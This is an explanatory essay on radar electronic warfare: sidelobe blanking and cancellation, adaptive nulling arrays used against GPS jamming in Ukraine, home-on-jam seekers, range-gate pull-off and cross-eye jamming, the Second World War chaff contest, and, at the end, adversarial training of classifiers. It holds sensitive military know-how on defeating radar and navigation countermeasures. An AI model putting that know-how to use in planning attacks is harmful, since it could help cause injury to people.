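A sidelobe blanker uses an auxiliary antenna that is about equally sensitive in every direction. Its gain is slightly higher than that of the main antenna's sidelobes but far lower than that of the main beam. An echo received through the main beam is therefore much stronger in the main channel, while a signal received through a sidelobe is stronger in the auxiliary channel.

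After each pulse, the radar compares the main channel's power $u$ with the auxiliary channel's power $v$ at each range. If $v$ is greater than $F u$, where $F$ is a threshold the designer sets, the radar discards the main channel's output at that range.

Suppose the auxiliary antenna's gain is 26 dB below the main beam and 4 dB above the strongest sidelobe. A target in the main beam is then 400 times stronger in the main channel than in the auxiliary channel, while a pulse that enters through the strongest sidelobe is 2.5 times stronger in the auxiliary channel. Without noise, a threshold of $F=1$ would separate the two perfectly.

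Noise makes the decision statistical, so the radar can blank a real target in the main beam or mistake a sidelobe signal for one. Farina describes the decision as a choice among three hypotheses: both channels contain only noise, there is a target in the main beam, or there is a target or interference in the sidelobes. The radar reports nothing in the first case, reports a detection in the second and blanks the output in the third.

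For a steady main-beam echo $S$ times as strong as the noise, with only noise in the auxiliary channel, the probability of blanking the target is

$$P_{TB} = \frac{1}{1+F}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{F S}{1+F}\right).$$

With $S = 20$ and $F = 1$, the radar blanks about one real echo in 44,000, but it also accepts about 3% of sidelobe pulses that are 10 times as strong as the noise in the main channel. Lowering $F$ to 0.1 stops nearly all of those pulses but also blanks roughly 15% of the real echoes. *Performance of Sidelobe Blanking Systems* (Maisel, 1968) analyzes this trade-off by relating the chance of detecting a target in the main beam to the chance of accepting one in the sidelobes.

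Maisel recommended blanking for strong targets in the sidelobes and for pulsed interference. Blanking handles both well because they occupy only a few ranges at a time. For example, 5,000 one-microsecond pulses per second fill 0.5% of the time, so the radar loses about one echo in 200. Blanking also works against a stand-off repeater that sends a few false echoes through the sidelobes, even if it copies the radar's waveform perfectly.

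Continuous noise from the side is stronger in the auxiliary channel at every range, so the radar blanks everything. An opponent who knows about the blanker can exploit this without transmitting continuously. If the radar's pulses are predictable, a stand-off jammer can time long bursts to cover the ranges where its own aircraft are flying, and the radar will discard the aircraft's echoes.

### Cancelling continuous noise

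Sidelobe cancellation, which P. Howells and S. Applebaum invented, subtracts the interference instead of discarding the output. It also uses an auxiliary antenna. The jamming reaches both antennas, so the auxiliary channel provides a copy of the jamming that the main antenna picks up through its sidelobes. The radar adjusts the copy's strength and phase, then subtracts it from the main antenna's output.

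Let $V_M$ be the signal in the main channel and $V_A$ the signal in the auxiliary channel, both written as complex numbers that carry strength and phase. The radar multiplies the auxiliary signal by a weight $w$, which leaves $V_M - wV_A$. The average power of this remainder is lowest when

$$w = \frac{E[V_M V_A^*]}{E[|V_A|^2]},$$

where $E$ means an average and the asterisk reverses the sign of the phase. The result depends on the correlation between the two channels,

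$$\rho = \frac{E[V_M V_A^*]}{\sqrt{E[|V_M|^2]\,E[|V_A|^2]}}.$$

The best weight removes the share $|\rho|^2$ of the jamming power and leaves the rest. The cancellation ratio, which is the jamming power before subtraction divided by the power afterwards, is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1-|\rho|^2}.$$

A squared correlation of 0.99 gives 20 dB of cancellation, and 0.999 gives 30 dB. Farina puts the usual practical limit at about 20 to 30 dB, although the theoretical limit is much higher. In the stand-off version of the Navy example, unless receiver noise limited the range first, 20 dB of cancellation would raise the burn-through range from about 22 to 68 kilometres, and 30 dB would raise it to about 122 kilometres.

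Small differences between the channels limit how much jamming can be cancelled. If the jamming reaches the auxiliary antenna slightly earlier or later than the main one, the two copies don't match exactly. For noise spread evenly over a 10 MHz band, a path difference of one metre limits cancellation to about 24 dB, and three metres limits it to about 15 dB. Designers therefore put the auxiliary antennas close to the centre of the main one. The two receivers also have to respond alike across the whole band, and each adds its own noise, which the other can't cancel.

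The radar has to keep estimating the weight as the antenna turns and the jammer moves. Farina describes two approaches. A closed-loop canceller feeds its output back and keeps adjusting the weight to reduce the remaining jamming. It is relatively cheap but must respond slowly to stay stable. A direct method calculates the weight from samples of the incoming signals, which is faster but requires more accurate components.

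An opponent can exploit a sidelobe canceller's slow response by switching between jammers in different directions. If the canceller takes one millisecond to settle and the jammers switch every two milliseconds, the canceller is out of adjustment half the time.

A canceller that responded within a single pulse could also cancel the target's echo. Designers slow it down to avoid this, so short bursts of interference can pass before it adjusts. A blanker is good at removing those bursts, so the two methods are useful together.

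### When jammers outnumber the channels

One auxiliary channel can cancel one jammer because a single complex weight can match the jammer's strength and phase in the main channel. A second jammer in a different direction generally needs a different weight. Suppose two independent jammers are equally strong in both channels, but the phase difference between the channels differs by 90 degrees between the jammers. The squared correlation between the channels is then only 0.5, so the best single weight achieves 3 dB of cancellation, even if the same equipment could achieve 30 dB against either jammer alone.

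With $N$ auxiliary antennas, the radar can choose $N$ weights and cancel jamming from up to $N$ directions. Writing the auxiliary signals as a vector $\mathbf V$, the best weights are

$$\mathbf W = \mathbf M^{-1}\mathbf R,$$

where $\mathbf M = E[\mathbf V^*\mathbf V^T]$ describes how the auxiliary signals correlate with each other, and $\mathbf R = E[V_M\mathbf V^*]$ describes how they correlate with the main signal. Inverting $\mathbf M$ accounts for the fact that several antennas receive the same jammers.

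Reflections also use up canceller channels. If a hillside reflects 1% of a jammer's power toward the radar, and the reflection arrives late enough to look independent of the direct signal, it behaves like a second, weaker jammer. A single-channel canceller would then typically reduce the jamming by only about 17 dB.

An adaptive array applies the same principle to all of an antenna's elements. The formula for its weights replaces $\mathbf R$ with the pattern of signals expected from a target in the chosen direction, so the array strengthens the target's signal while cancelling the interference. An array of $N$ elements can generally stay sensitive in one direction and form nulls (directions of almost no sensitivity) toward $N-1$ others. Farina noted that experimental systems in 1990 had only about 10 antennas because inverting larger matrices in time took too much computing power, though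 computing is a much weaker constraint now.

In classifier terms, the threat set of a canceller with $N$ auxiliaries contains almost any waveform from up to $N$ directions outside the main beam. An attacker can exceed the limit on directions by buying more jammers and placing them far enough apart. Exceeding the $\varepsilon$ in an image benchmark has no such cost.

### Jamming in the main beam

A canceller does little against a jammer in the same direction as the target, because a null there would also remove the target's echo. A jammer aboard the target is always in that direction, and a separate jammer can be too if it flies nearly in line with the target, as seen from the radar. For a 3-metre antenna at a wavelength of 3 centimetres, the main beam is about 1 kilometre wide at a range of 100 kilometres, so the alignment can be fairly loose.

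Designers can narrow the beam by using a larger antenna or a higher frequency. They can also use the jamming to find the jammer, because a radar can measure the jammer's direction even when the noise hides its range. Two radars in different places can each draw a line toward the jammer, and the lines cross at its position. With several jammers, some of the crossings can be false. Five jammers give each radar five lines, and the two sets of lines can cross at up to 25 points, only five of which are real jammer positions. A third radar can eliminate most of the false crossings.

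### Guiding a missile by the jamming

A missile with home-on-jam guidance steers toward the source of the jamming. Its seeker measures the direction of the signal, often by monopulse, which compares several beams formed at the same moment. If the jammer's bearing drifts, the missile turns until the bearing stays constant. This puts it on a collision course without requiring the jammer's range.

More jamming power hides an aircraft better from the radar but makes it easier for a home-on-jam missile to find. The jamming signal weakens with the square of the distance to the missile, so doubling the jammer's power lets the same seeker detect it from about 1.4 times as far away. Doubling the power also cuts the radar's burn-through range by the same factor. Radars face a similar danger from antiradiation missiles, which home on radar transmissions.

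Jammers on two or more aircraft can counter home-on-jam by taking turns transmitting, a tactic called blinking. The aircraft must all be inside the seeker's beam, or the seeker can follow one of them. The missile turns toward one jammer, then another, and may end up heading between them. Farina gives typical switching rates of 0.1 to 10 times a second for breaking a tracking radar's hold on a target's angle, and says blinking can also confuse homing missiles.

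Blinking works by delaying the missile's turn toward one aircraft. To move sideways by a distance $d$ in a time $t$, a missile needs an average sideways acceleration of $2d/t^2$. Suppose two aircraft are 500 metres apart and the missile is heading for the midpoint, so it has to move 250 metres sideways to hit either one. With three seconds left, that takes about 6 times the acceleration of gravity. With one second left, it takes about 51 times, which is more than many missiles can achieve.

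Attackers can also put the transmitter on an expendable platform, such as a decoy or a small unmanned aircraft, or keep the jammer beyond the missile's range. But a stand-off jammer that works through the sidelobes needs far more power, and sidelobe cancellation could raise that requirement another hundredfold or more.

Home-on-jam does not strengthen the target's echo or remove noise, so it does not improve the radar's detection while the jammer keeps transmitting. Any improvement comes from what the jammer's operators do to avoid being hit. If they switch off, the radar can detect the aircraft again. If they withdraw, sidelobe defences become useful. But if they use decoys that cost less than the missiles, they can keep jamming and use up the defender's missiles. Home-on-jam is a general defence because it works against almost any strong transmission, but its benefit to the radar depends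 on how much the attacker would lose if a jammer were hit.

### Anti-jam navigation antennas in Ukraine

Many of the Russian bombs and drones used in Ukraine carry satellite navigation receivers, which Ukrainian forces jam. Russia has responded with adaptive arrays called controlled reception pattern antennas, including the Kometa family. These compare the signals received at several antenna elements and form nulls toward the jammers. Satellites and ground jammers usually lie in different directions, so the arrays can often reject the jamming without losing the satellite signals.

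The number of antenna elements has grown quickly. According to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026), reports emerged in March 2024 that Russian guided bombs had begun to switch from four-element to eight-element antennas. Versions with 12 elements followed in April 2025. That November, radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov reported a 16-element antenna on a jet-powered guided bomb (Militarnyi, *More Resistant to Electronic Warfare*). Mukhina (2026) reported in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* that Russian drones would probably carry 20 elements by September 2026.

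Ukrainian jammer designers have tried to keep pace with Russian antennas by jamming from more directions. Trench Art's *To Deflect Russia's 'Miracle' Glide-Bombs, a Ukrainian Team Invented a New Jammer* describes Night Watch, a team whose leader uses the name Alchemist. When eight-channel antennas appeared, the team built eight-fold jamming coverage. This agrees with the theory, since an eight-element array can form only seven nulls and jamming from an eighth direction should overwhelm it. After Russia added four more channels, Alchemist said jamming them would take 12-fold coverage.

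Night Watch could surround power stations and cities with jammers, and Alchemist says no bombs landed within 250 yards of their targets in the covered areas. Ukrainian forces can't surround the front line, because Russia holds the ground on the other side, and jamming from one side leaves the bomb's antenna with fewer directions to reject. The team therefore built Lima Focus, apparently a directional jammer that concentrates its power. Alchemist says bombing stopped within a week near one village in Kharkiv Oblast, but the team has an interest in reporting success, and Russian commanders may have had other reasons for bombing elsewhere.

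Concentrating the jammer's power can work because a null never removes the jamming completely. Militarnyi's *How Shahed Locks Onto Targets* gives the example of a 100-watt transmitter. If its antenna concentrated that power a hundredfold, the jamming would reach a receiver 10 kilometres away about 82 dB stronger than the ordinary civilian GPS signal. A 30 dB null would leave 52 dB. GPS's spread-spectrum processing gain for this signal is only about 43 dB, so the receiver would still fail. With a 50 dB null, it might keep working. Shielding by the weapon's own body would also help.

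Matching the antennas just by adding jammers is harder. Suppose each jammer reaches 10 kilometres, and every point in an area of 10,000 square kilometres must be within reach of as many jammers as the antenna has elements. Four-element antennas would require at least 127 jammers and 16-element antennas at least 509, even with perfect spacing. Russia only has to change the antenna on each weapon, although it has a great many weapons. *How Shahed Locks Onto Targets* similarly warns that Ukraine would eventually need a jammer in almost every house.

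The available figures suggest that this is a burden. *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, November 2026) cited intelligence officials and experts who said that Ukraine needed roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded Shahed, a long-range attack drone. *Russia is upgrading Kometa antennas to 16, 20, and 32 elements* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Russia had ordered more than 100,000 Kometa modules. Even the Gerbera, a cheap drone that Russia uses partly as a decoy, has received better antennas, according to *Ukrainian defense official explains how Russia upgraded its Gerbera drones* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026).

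An antenna's element count can overstate its protection if the elements are split between frequency bands. *Why Russian guided bombs are becoming more accurate* (Texty.org.ua, 2026) says that some bombs carry two 16-element antennas, and that jamming such a 32-element system takes interference from at least 32 directions. That would be about right if all 32 elements worked together on one band. But *32-Element CRPA Antenna, Likely Manufactured in Alabuga, Was Found* (Militarnyi, 2026) describes a 32-element unit from a Geran-4 drone as two 16-element arrays, one for each of two satellite bands. Each array could form only about 15 nulls in its own band, so 16 well-separated jammers transmitting on both bands might be enough to jam the unit.

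Texty.org.ua also looked for the effect in satellite images. In June 2025, its researchers counted 704 bomb craters in an area near Selidovo, on the Pokrovsk front. Of these, 285 lay outside open fields, 1.3 times the roughly 218 expected from random bombing. On the Huliaipole front between May and July 2026, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5. The researchers attribute the improvement to better antennas.

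The timing fits, since accuracy improved noticeably in late 2025 and early 2026, when the 16-element antennas were spreading. But the study compares different places as well as different years, and the researchers don't know where the bombs were aimed. Changes in tactics or targets could account for some of the difference. Accuracy fell slightly between May and July 2026, which the researchers think may be because Ukrainian jamming was catching up.

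Some drones navigate without satellites, so extra jammers on the satellite bands have no effect on them. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, Beskrestnov says that two jamming zones over Kyiv stop drones that rely on GPS or a radio link, but that autonomous ones still reach the city.

### Bombs that home on GPS jammers

Russian jamming has caused Ukraine similar trouble. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told members of the US Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. TWZ's *JDAM-ER Winged Bombs With Seekers That Home In On GPS Jammers* cites Patt's testimony and reports one American response.

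In May 2024, the US Air Force awarded a $23.6 million contract for seekers that home on GPS jammers. It intended them for Ukraine's extended-range JDAMs, which are ordinary bombs fitted with wings and a guidance kit. The contractor, Scientific Applications and Research Associates, had worked with the Air Force on a 2020 test of such seekers on smaller bombs. The company was expected to finish by October 2025, according to the contract notice published by Defense Daily.

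A JDAM that loses GPS can continue on inertial navigation, which tracks the bomb's motion from its last known position. According to Army Recognition, half the bombs land within about 5 metres of the target with GPS, and this radius rises toward 30 metres after jamming. A seeker that homes on the jamming signal lets the bomb attack the jammer, and the weapons that follow may then receive GPS again. The seeker doesn't restore the lost accuracy against other targets.

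The crew of a ground jammer can switch it off if they suspect an attack, but that may not protect them. They can't move far during a bomb's flight, and a bomb that has already estimated the jammer's position could continue toward it by inertial navigation. TWZ expects the threat alone to make crews transmit less, or at least for shorter periods before moving. Even a bomb that missed could then help other weapons by reducing jamming, as long as crews believed the next one might hit.

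Ukraine still has good reason to want Russian jammers turned off. In May 2026, the US State Department approved the sale of another 1,532 JDAM kits for an estimated $373.6 million, Janes reported. These kits also use GPS, so their accuracy will depend partly on how often Russian crews risk transmitting.

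## Fixes aimed at one jammer, and how long they take

Some jamming techniques exploit the way a particular radar tracks its target, and designers often respond by changing only that part of the radar. Such a fix can be cheap and very effective, at least until the attacker changes the technique. Its value therefore depends partly on how long it takes to build and how soon an attacker can get around it.

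### Stealing the range gate

Range-gate pull-off draws a radar's tracking window away from the aircraft with strong copies of the echo that arrive later and later. The jammer has to increase the delay gradually because, as Masters explains, some trackers reject any target whose movement is physically impossible. If a radar ignores targets that accelerate at more than 10 times gravity, the false target needs at least 5.5 seconds to move 1,500 metres from an aircraft in steady flight.

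The radar can also measure a target's speed in two ways, from its changing range and from its Doppler shift. If the false target recedes from the aircraft at 300 metres a second, its Doppler shift at a wavelength of 3 centimetres should differ from the aircraft's by 20 kilohertz. A jammer that only delays the pulse doesn't produce that difference, so the radar can reject the copy unless the jammer also shifts the frequency to match the delay.

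Leading-edge tracking works however the false target moves, as long as the repeater's copy arrives after the real echo. If the repeater takes 50 nanoseconds to respond, the radar can track the first 50 nanoseconds of the real echo, equivalent to 7.5 metres of range, before the copy overlaps it.

The jammer can hide that front edge with a cover pulse, a burst that starts before the echo and ends after it. Suppose the radar sends a one-microsecond pulse every 1,000 microseconds. The jammer waits 998 microseconds after one pulse arrives, then transmits noise for 5 microseconds. The next pulse arrives 2 microseconds into the burst, so the aircraft's echo travels back to the radar with noise on both sides of it. According to EMSOPEDIA's *Cover Pulse (Radar)*, short bursts can also escape the circuits that normally let a radar track a continuous noise jammer by its own signal.

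A cover pulse works only if the jammer can predict the next radar pulse. If the radar varies the interval at random between 950 and 1,050 microseconds, the jammer must transmit for 105 microseconds to be sure of the same cover. At the same peak power, that takes 21 times the energy and fills nearly 16 kilometres of range with noise. This is close to ordinary noise jamming, which burn-through and home-on-jam already limit.

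### Misleading a scanning tracker

Many older tracking radars found a target's direction by moving one beam in a small circle around it, a method called conical scanning. If the target is in the centre of the circle, the strength of the echo stays constant. If it is above the centre, the echo is strongest when the beam points up and weakest when it points down, so the tracker turns the antenna upward.

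An inverse-gain jammer measures the same rise and fall in the radar's signal at the aircraft, and repeats the signal with the pattern reversed. Suppose the echo has average power $S$ and varies by a fraction $m$ over each scan, while the jamming arrives with average power $J$ and varies by a fraction $n$ in the opposite direction. The tracker measures a variation of roughly

$$\frac{mS-nJ}{S+J}.$$

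If both fractions are 0.2 and the jamming is four times as strong as the echo, the result is −0.12. The sign has changed, so the tracker turns away from the aircraft and eventually loses it. Masters notes that it is very difficult to set the repeater's gain exactly. Practical jammers therefore tend to switch the repeater on when the radar's signal is weak and off when it is strong.

Designers can hide this pattern from the jammer by holding the transmitting beam still and scanning only the receiving antenna. The aircraft then receives a steady signal, but the radar still processes any variation at its scan rate as an error in direction. Operators who know that rate can vary the jammer's power to match, and those who don't can sweep the modulation through all the likely rates.

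Sweeping disrupts the radar only part of the time. If the scan rate could be anywhere from 20 to 60 cycles a second, and the tracker responds to modulation within 1 cycle a second of its own rate, a steady sweep across that range affects it 5% of the time. That may still be enough to break the track. The radar can make the jammer's task harder again by varying its scan rate.

Monopulse removes the need to scan, because the radar compares several beams at once. If two neighbouring beams receive signals of strength $A$ and $B$, the radar can find the direction from

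$$\frac{A-B}{A+B}.$$

If a jammer makes its signal ten times stronger, both $A$ and $B$ increase tenfold and their ratio stays the same. A single source therefore can't change the ratio by varying its signal strength, even in a pattern nobody has tried yet.

A designer might adopt monopulse just to stop inverse-gain jamming, but it protects against every technique that depends on the radar comparing echoes over time. Monopulse relies on the geometry of a single source, so it is much closer to general hardening than scanning only on reception is. It also costs more, because the radar needs several closely matched receiving channels.

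Monopulse still depends on assumptions that a jammer can violate. One is that the signal has roughly the polarization, or wave orientation, that the antenna is designed to receive. An antenna usually also responds weakly to the opposite polarization, with differently shaped beams, so a cross-polarized signal can produce a false direction. If the antenna is 25 dB less sensitive to that polarization, the jammer needs over 300 times the power for the same received strength.

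Another assumption is that the signal comes from one place. A cross-eye jammer transmits two signals, half a cycle out of step, from separated antennas, for example on an aircraft's wingtips. If the antennas are 10 metres apart and the weaker signal has 90% of the other's amplitude, the radar's aim moves about 95 metres from the midpoint between them. At 50%, it moves only 15 metres.

The better the two signals match, the more they cancel. With a 90% match, they deliver only 1% of the power the stronger would deliver alone, and that power still has to overwhelm the aircraft's echo. Masters calls cross-eye effective against radars that compare phase, but elsewhere calls it only marginally effective against monopulse. The difficulty of matching the signals may explain the difference.

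### Window and the Würzburg radar

The race to fix Germany's Würzburg radar during the Second World War is well documented. The Würzburg directed anti-aircraft guns, and a larger version guided night fighters. On the night of 24 July 1943, British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped Window, strips of metal foil now known as chaff. A strip reflects most strongly when it is about half a wavelength long, which was roughly 27 centimetres for the Würzburg's 53.6-centimetre wavelength. Each bomber released a bundle of 2,000 strips every minute.

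This cut bomber losses from 5.4% to 1.5%, according to a 1987 Air Force pamphlet in USAF Test Pilot School's *Electronic Combat Systems* (1989).

German engineers had expected something like this. *Düppel considerations* (Düppel was the German name for chaff) summarizes a wartime timetable of their work. The air ministry called for immediate action in October 1942, and in January 1943 the test centre at Werneuchen pointed to a Doppler technique as a possible answer. The engineers demonstrated a version of this fix, Würzlaus, on 10 August 1943, 17 days after the Hamburg raid. They demonstrated an improved version and a second fix, Nürnberg, on 11 September.

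Price (1985) reports in *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA* that both were in large-scale use by November. The crash programme therefore took 14 to 18 weeks from the first raid to widespread use, even though the engineers had chosen their main method more than six months before the raid.

Würzlaus let Würzburg operators follow a bomber through chaff, or foil strips, by detecting movement. The strips weigh so little for their size that the air slows them almost immediately, and they drift with the wind. A bomber approaching at 100 metres a second shifts the frequency of the radar's echo by about 373 cycles a second, while chaff drifting at 10 metres a second shifts it by only 37. The method didn't work when the bomber was flying across the radar's line of sight, because its Doppler shift was then close to zero.

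Nürnberg let operators listen for propellers, whose turning blades make an aircraft's echo rise and fall. A three-bladed propeller that turns 1,200 times a minute, for example, makes the echo rise and fall 60 times a second. Operators with headphones could hear this as a steady tone, which chaff doesn't produce, and so pick out the aircraft.

Both fixes worked in light chaff, but Price says that heavy chaff was liable to swamp them. If the chaff reflects 100 times as much as the aircraft, a filter that removes 99% of the chaff's echo still leaves an echo as strong as the aircraft's. The Allies could therefore beat these fixes by dropping more foil, without a new technique. The US Eighth Air Force, which began using chaff in December 1943, used 40 tons in February 1944 and 355 tons in May.

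A wartime American radar magazine, reproduced in *RCM (also known ECM) versus Wurzburg (Würzburg)*, counted at least six modifications to the radar and reported that the anti-jamming devices reduced its range. American analysts at first thought this loss made the devices ineffective, but they changed their minds after prisoners captured in Normandy said the modifications were useful. Nearly all the small Würzburgs around Cherbourg had some or all of the modifications.

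Bomber loss rates rose again after Hamburg, but too soon for these fixes to be the main reason. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, part of an official history, gives losses of 7.6% for a raid on Berlin at the end of August and 6.3% for another on 3 September. At that point Würzlaus had only just reached the demonstration stage, and Nürnberg had not yet been demonstrated.

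The German night fighters had instead changed their tactics to a method called Wild Boar, in which they gathered over the target and looked for bombers by the light of the fires and flares. A radar operator on one of these missions recalled that "radar had nothing to do with our success that night". Berlin was also a different target, deep inside Germany, so the higher losses can't be attributed to the new tactics alone. Switching to searching by sight took about a month, much less time than changing the radars.

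### Carpet and the Würzburg's new frequencies

In October 1943, American bombers began using another countermeasure over Germany, a noise jammer called Carpet. In its first four raids, it seemed to reduce losses sharply. Bombers in the two groups that carried it flew 186 sorties and lost 14 aircraft, or 7.5%. The other bombers flew 1,066 sorties and lost 134, or 12.6%.

Carpet can't have caused all of that difference. Price says that fighters shot down about two-thirds of the American bombers lost that autumn, and Carpet did nothing against fighters. Even if Carpet had prevented every loss to guns, losses should have been about 8.4%, which is two-thirds of 12.6%. The Carpet groups had lower losses than that, which suggests that luck or their place in the formation also helped.

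The Germans were better prepared for noise than they had been for chaff. After British paratroops captured a Würzburg in February 1942, the Luftwaffe expected jamming and ordered a modification called Wismar, a slow, manual form of frequency agility. With it, a good crew could change frequency within a band in under a minute, and a mechanic could move the radar to a second band in about four minutes. The Luftwaffe began fitting Wismar as soon as Carpet appeared and had modified a substantial proportion of the radars by March 1944.

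Wismar worked badly with Würzlaus, however, because someone had to readjust Würzlaus carefully after each change of frequency, which took considerable time. The Allies were now using chaff and noise together, and each fix addressed only one of them. A crew could escape the noise or filter out the chaff, but couldn't quickly do both.

The wider choice of frequencies still caused the Americans difficulty. In 1943, a formation of 20 bombers with their Carpets tuned half a megahertz apart could cover the whole Würzburg band. By the summer of 1944, the radars operated between 517 and 566 megahertz and the bombers were flying in smaller formations, so the same arrangement left gaps.

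The Americans equipped some bombers to record the radars' frequencies. Analysts in England used these and other recordings to send every heavy bomber unit a weekly chart of where the radars were operating, which ground crews used to tune the jammers. From May 1944, some aircraft carried receivers that let an operator find a radar and tune a jammer to it in flight.

The radar magazine reported that one bomb group lost 2.55% of its sorties to guns in July, when it used pre-tuned jammers, and 0.4% in August, after it began tuning them in the air. The historian who annotated the article doubts the comparison because Germany's situation was changing quickly. The comparison also covers just one group over two months, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from the new receivers.

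### Reprogramming threat libraries

The weekly frequency charts were an early form of what armed forces now call reprogramming. A modern aircraft carries a warning receiver that measures the radar signals around it and compares them with a threat library, a file listing the frequencies, pulse lengths, pulse intervals and scanning patterns of known radars. Other mission data specify which technique the aircraft's jammer should use against each radar.

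These libraries are mostly for jammers and warning receivers, not radars. When an opponent introduces a new radar or changes an old one, aircraft crews need new data to recognize and jam it. A radar's own protection depends mainly on its hardware, signal processing and operating modes. Engineers update these separately, but both kinds of update involve the same five stages.

The first step is to detect the signal, which can take luck because a receiver has to be tuned to the right frequency while the radar's beam points toward it. An opponent may also save some modes for wartime so that nobody can record them earlier. Analysts then have to identify any unfamiliar signal, which could come from a new radar, a new mode of a known one, or a friendly transmitter missing from the library.

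Programmers next write an entry that describes the signal and select a jamming technique. If they set the entry's limits too narrowly, the receiver will miss the radar when its signal varies, but if they set them too widely, the crew will get warnings about harmless transmitters. Testing has to catch both mistakes. Masters describes tests in laboratories and on flight ranges with simulated threats, which check whether a system recognizes a radar among many others and ranks the most urgent dangers correctly.

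Price describes a case in which engineers had no time to test their fix. In August 1943, German aircraft began attacking ships with radio-controlled missiles. The US Naval Research Laboratory didn't know the missiles' frequencies, so a team modified some 20 pairs of receivers to search for them and built about five jammers by hand. Crews took each jammer to sea as soon as it was finished. Two destroyers used them against a missile attack on 26 November, 93 days after the missiles' first use in combat. The missiles used different channels, so the operators couldn't jam them all at once, and a troopship sank with heavy loss of life.

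Distribution can fail as well. Before the invasion of Sicily, the US sent bombers with new jammers to a depot in North Africa. The jammers were so secret that the aircraft manual didn't list them, so the depot's staff, who checked each bomber against the manual, took them out. Only four aircraft left with their jammers still installed. Copying software is easier than installing a jammer, but every aircraft still needs the right version, and its crew has to know what has changed.

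The pamphlet that the USAF Test Pilot School reprinted shows that by 1987 the US Air Force had an organized process for such fixes, called Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming. It also describes the history of aircraft countermeasures as largely a series of reactions, most of them crash programmes. Masters notes that most information about equipment in service is classified. Current response times are more sensitive than historical ones, because publishing them would tell opponents roughly how long a new signal could go unanswered.

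Since about 2010, DARPA has tried to move some of these stages into the equipment. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (2025) describes two DARPA programmes. Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare, which began in 2010, aimed to detect unfamiliar radio links, learn to jam them and judge whether the jamming had worked. Adaptive Radar Countermeasures followed in 2012 and targeted programmable radars whose behaviour and waveforms are not known in advance.

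Later work has focused on recognizing signals that are missing from the library. In 2024, the US Air Force gave the Southwest Research Institute a $6.4 million contract for algorithms that extract the main features of radar signals, then sort millions of pulses into groups. These algorithms could greatly shorten diagnosis, because analysts on the ground would no longer have to identify every signal before an aircraft could respond.

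Faster diagnosis doesn't solve the testing problem. If a system devises a jamming technique during a flight, nobody has tested that technique on a range. Because the system can't see the radar's display, it also has to infer whether the technique worked from what the radar does next, which an opponent could fake. In December 2025, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that forces had deployed some of these tools for testing and evaluation but had not yet fully integrated them or put them into operational use.

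### A simple model of exposure

A simple model can show how the speed of fixes compares with general hardening. Its numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real radar. Suppose a new jamming technique appears every $T$ days, engineers take $f$ days to fix the radar against it, and general hardening stops a share $h$ of the techniques from the start. If $f$ is no longer than $T$, the share of time during which some technique works against the radar is

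$$E = \frac{f}{T}(1-h).$$

With a new technique every 90 days, the model gives these results:

| Defence | Share of time exposed | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes take 30 days | 33% | 122 |
| Fixes take 15 days | 17% | 61 |
| Fixes take 30 days, and hardening stops 60% of techniques | 13% | 49 |
| Fixes take 15 days, and hardening stops 60% of techniques | 7% | 24 |

Halving the time to a fix reduces exposure as much as hardening that stops half of all techniques. The effects multiply, so a designer who has done one still halves the remaining exposure by doing the other.

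The model assumes that new techniques arrive at regular intervals, that the opponent uses each one immediately, and that each works completely until the fix arrives and never works again. The regular timing has little effect on the result. If techniques arrived at random but still averaged one every 90 days, the 33% would fall to 28%, because some periods of exposure would overlap.

Slow fixes change the results much more. If each fix took 100 days, roughly the shortest time the Germans needed to get Würzlaus and Nürnberg into widespread use, the radar would always be exposed to at least one technique. Halving that time would leave it exposed 56% of the time. If fixes still took 100 days but hardening stopped 60% of techniques, the radar would be exposed about 44% of the time, assuming the techniques that got through were evenly spaced.

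Assuming that a fix ends the threat favors the defender. Heavy chaff overcame Würzlaus with no change in technique, and Wismar made Würzlaus harder to use. Each new fix may also take longer to test on a radar that already has many.

The benefit of hardening depends on how the opponent responds. If jammer designers know what the hardening stops, they can work only on techniques that get through it. They might still produce a working technique every 90 days, and the radar's exposure would return to 33%. To keep exposure at 13%, the hardening would have to slow jammer designers to one working technique every 225 days.

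An opponent can also save a new technique for an important attack, and the yearly average is then a poor measure of the danger. Bomber Command ended its main series of raids on Hamburg on 3 August 1943, a week before German engineers demonstrated Würzlaus.

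## Adversarial training and retraining on known attacks

When someone fools a classifier, its builders can collect the altered inputs, label them correctly and retrain the model with these examples included. This threat-specific fix may take only days once the examples are available, whereas German engineers needed at least 14 weeks to get their chaff filters into widespread use. People often call this kind of retraining adversarial training, but the name also covers a more ambitious method that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018. In their method, the training program searches for new attacks on the model at every step.

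Both methods adjust the model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. A common choice is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when $p$ is 90% and about 3.1 when $p$ is 4.5%. Let $\ell(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. Retraining on stored attacks looks for the weights that minimize

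$$\sum_i \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \sum_j \ell(\theta, a_j, y_j),$$

where the $x_i$ are ordinary examples and the $a_j$ are the stored attacks, which stay the same throughout training. The method of Madry and colleagues instead aims at

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in T(x)} \ell(\theta, x', y)\right],$$

where $T(x)$ is the threat set. The inner maximum is the worst that an attacker can do to the current model, and the outer minimum chooses weights that make this worst case as mild as possible on average. The worst alteration depends on the weights, so whenever the model learns to resist one alteration, the search moves on to another. The objective contains no particular attack technique, only the limits of the threat set, which makes it look much more like general hardening.

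### Retraining a radar-image detector

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, examined whether an opponent could hide a valuable vehicle from US military AI. They imagined a system that combined cameras, intercepted communications and synthetic aperture radar, which forms images by combining echoes collected along the sensor's path.

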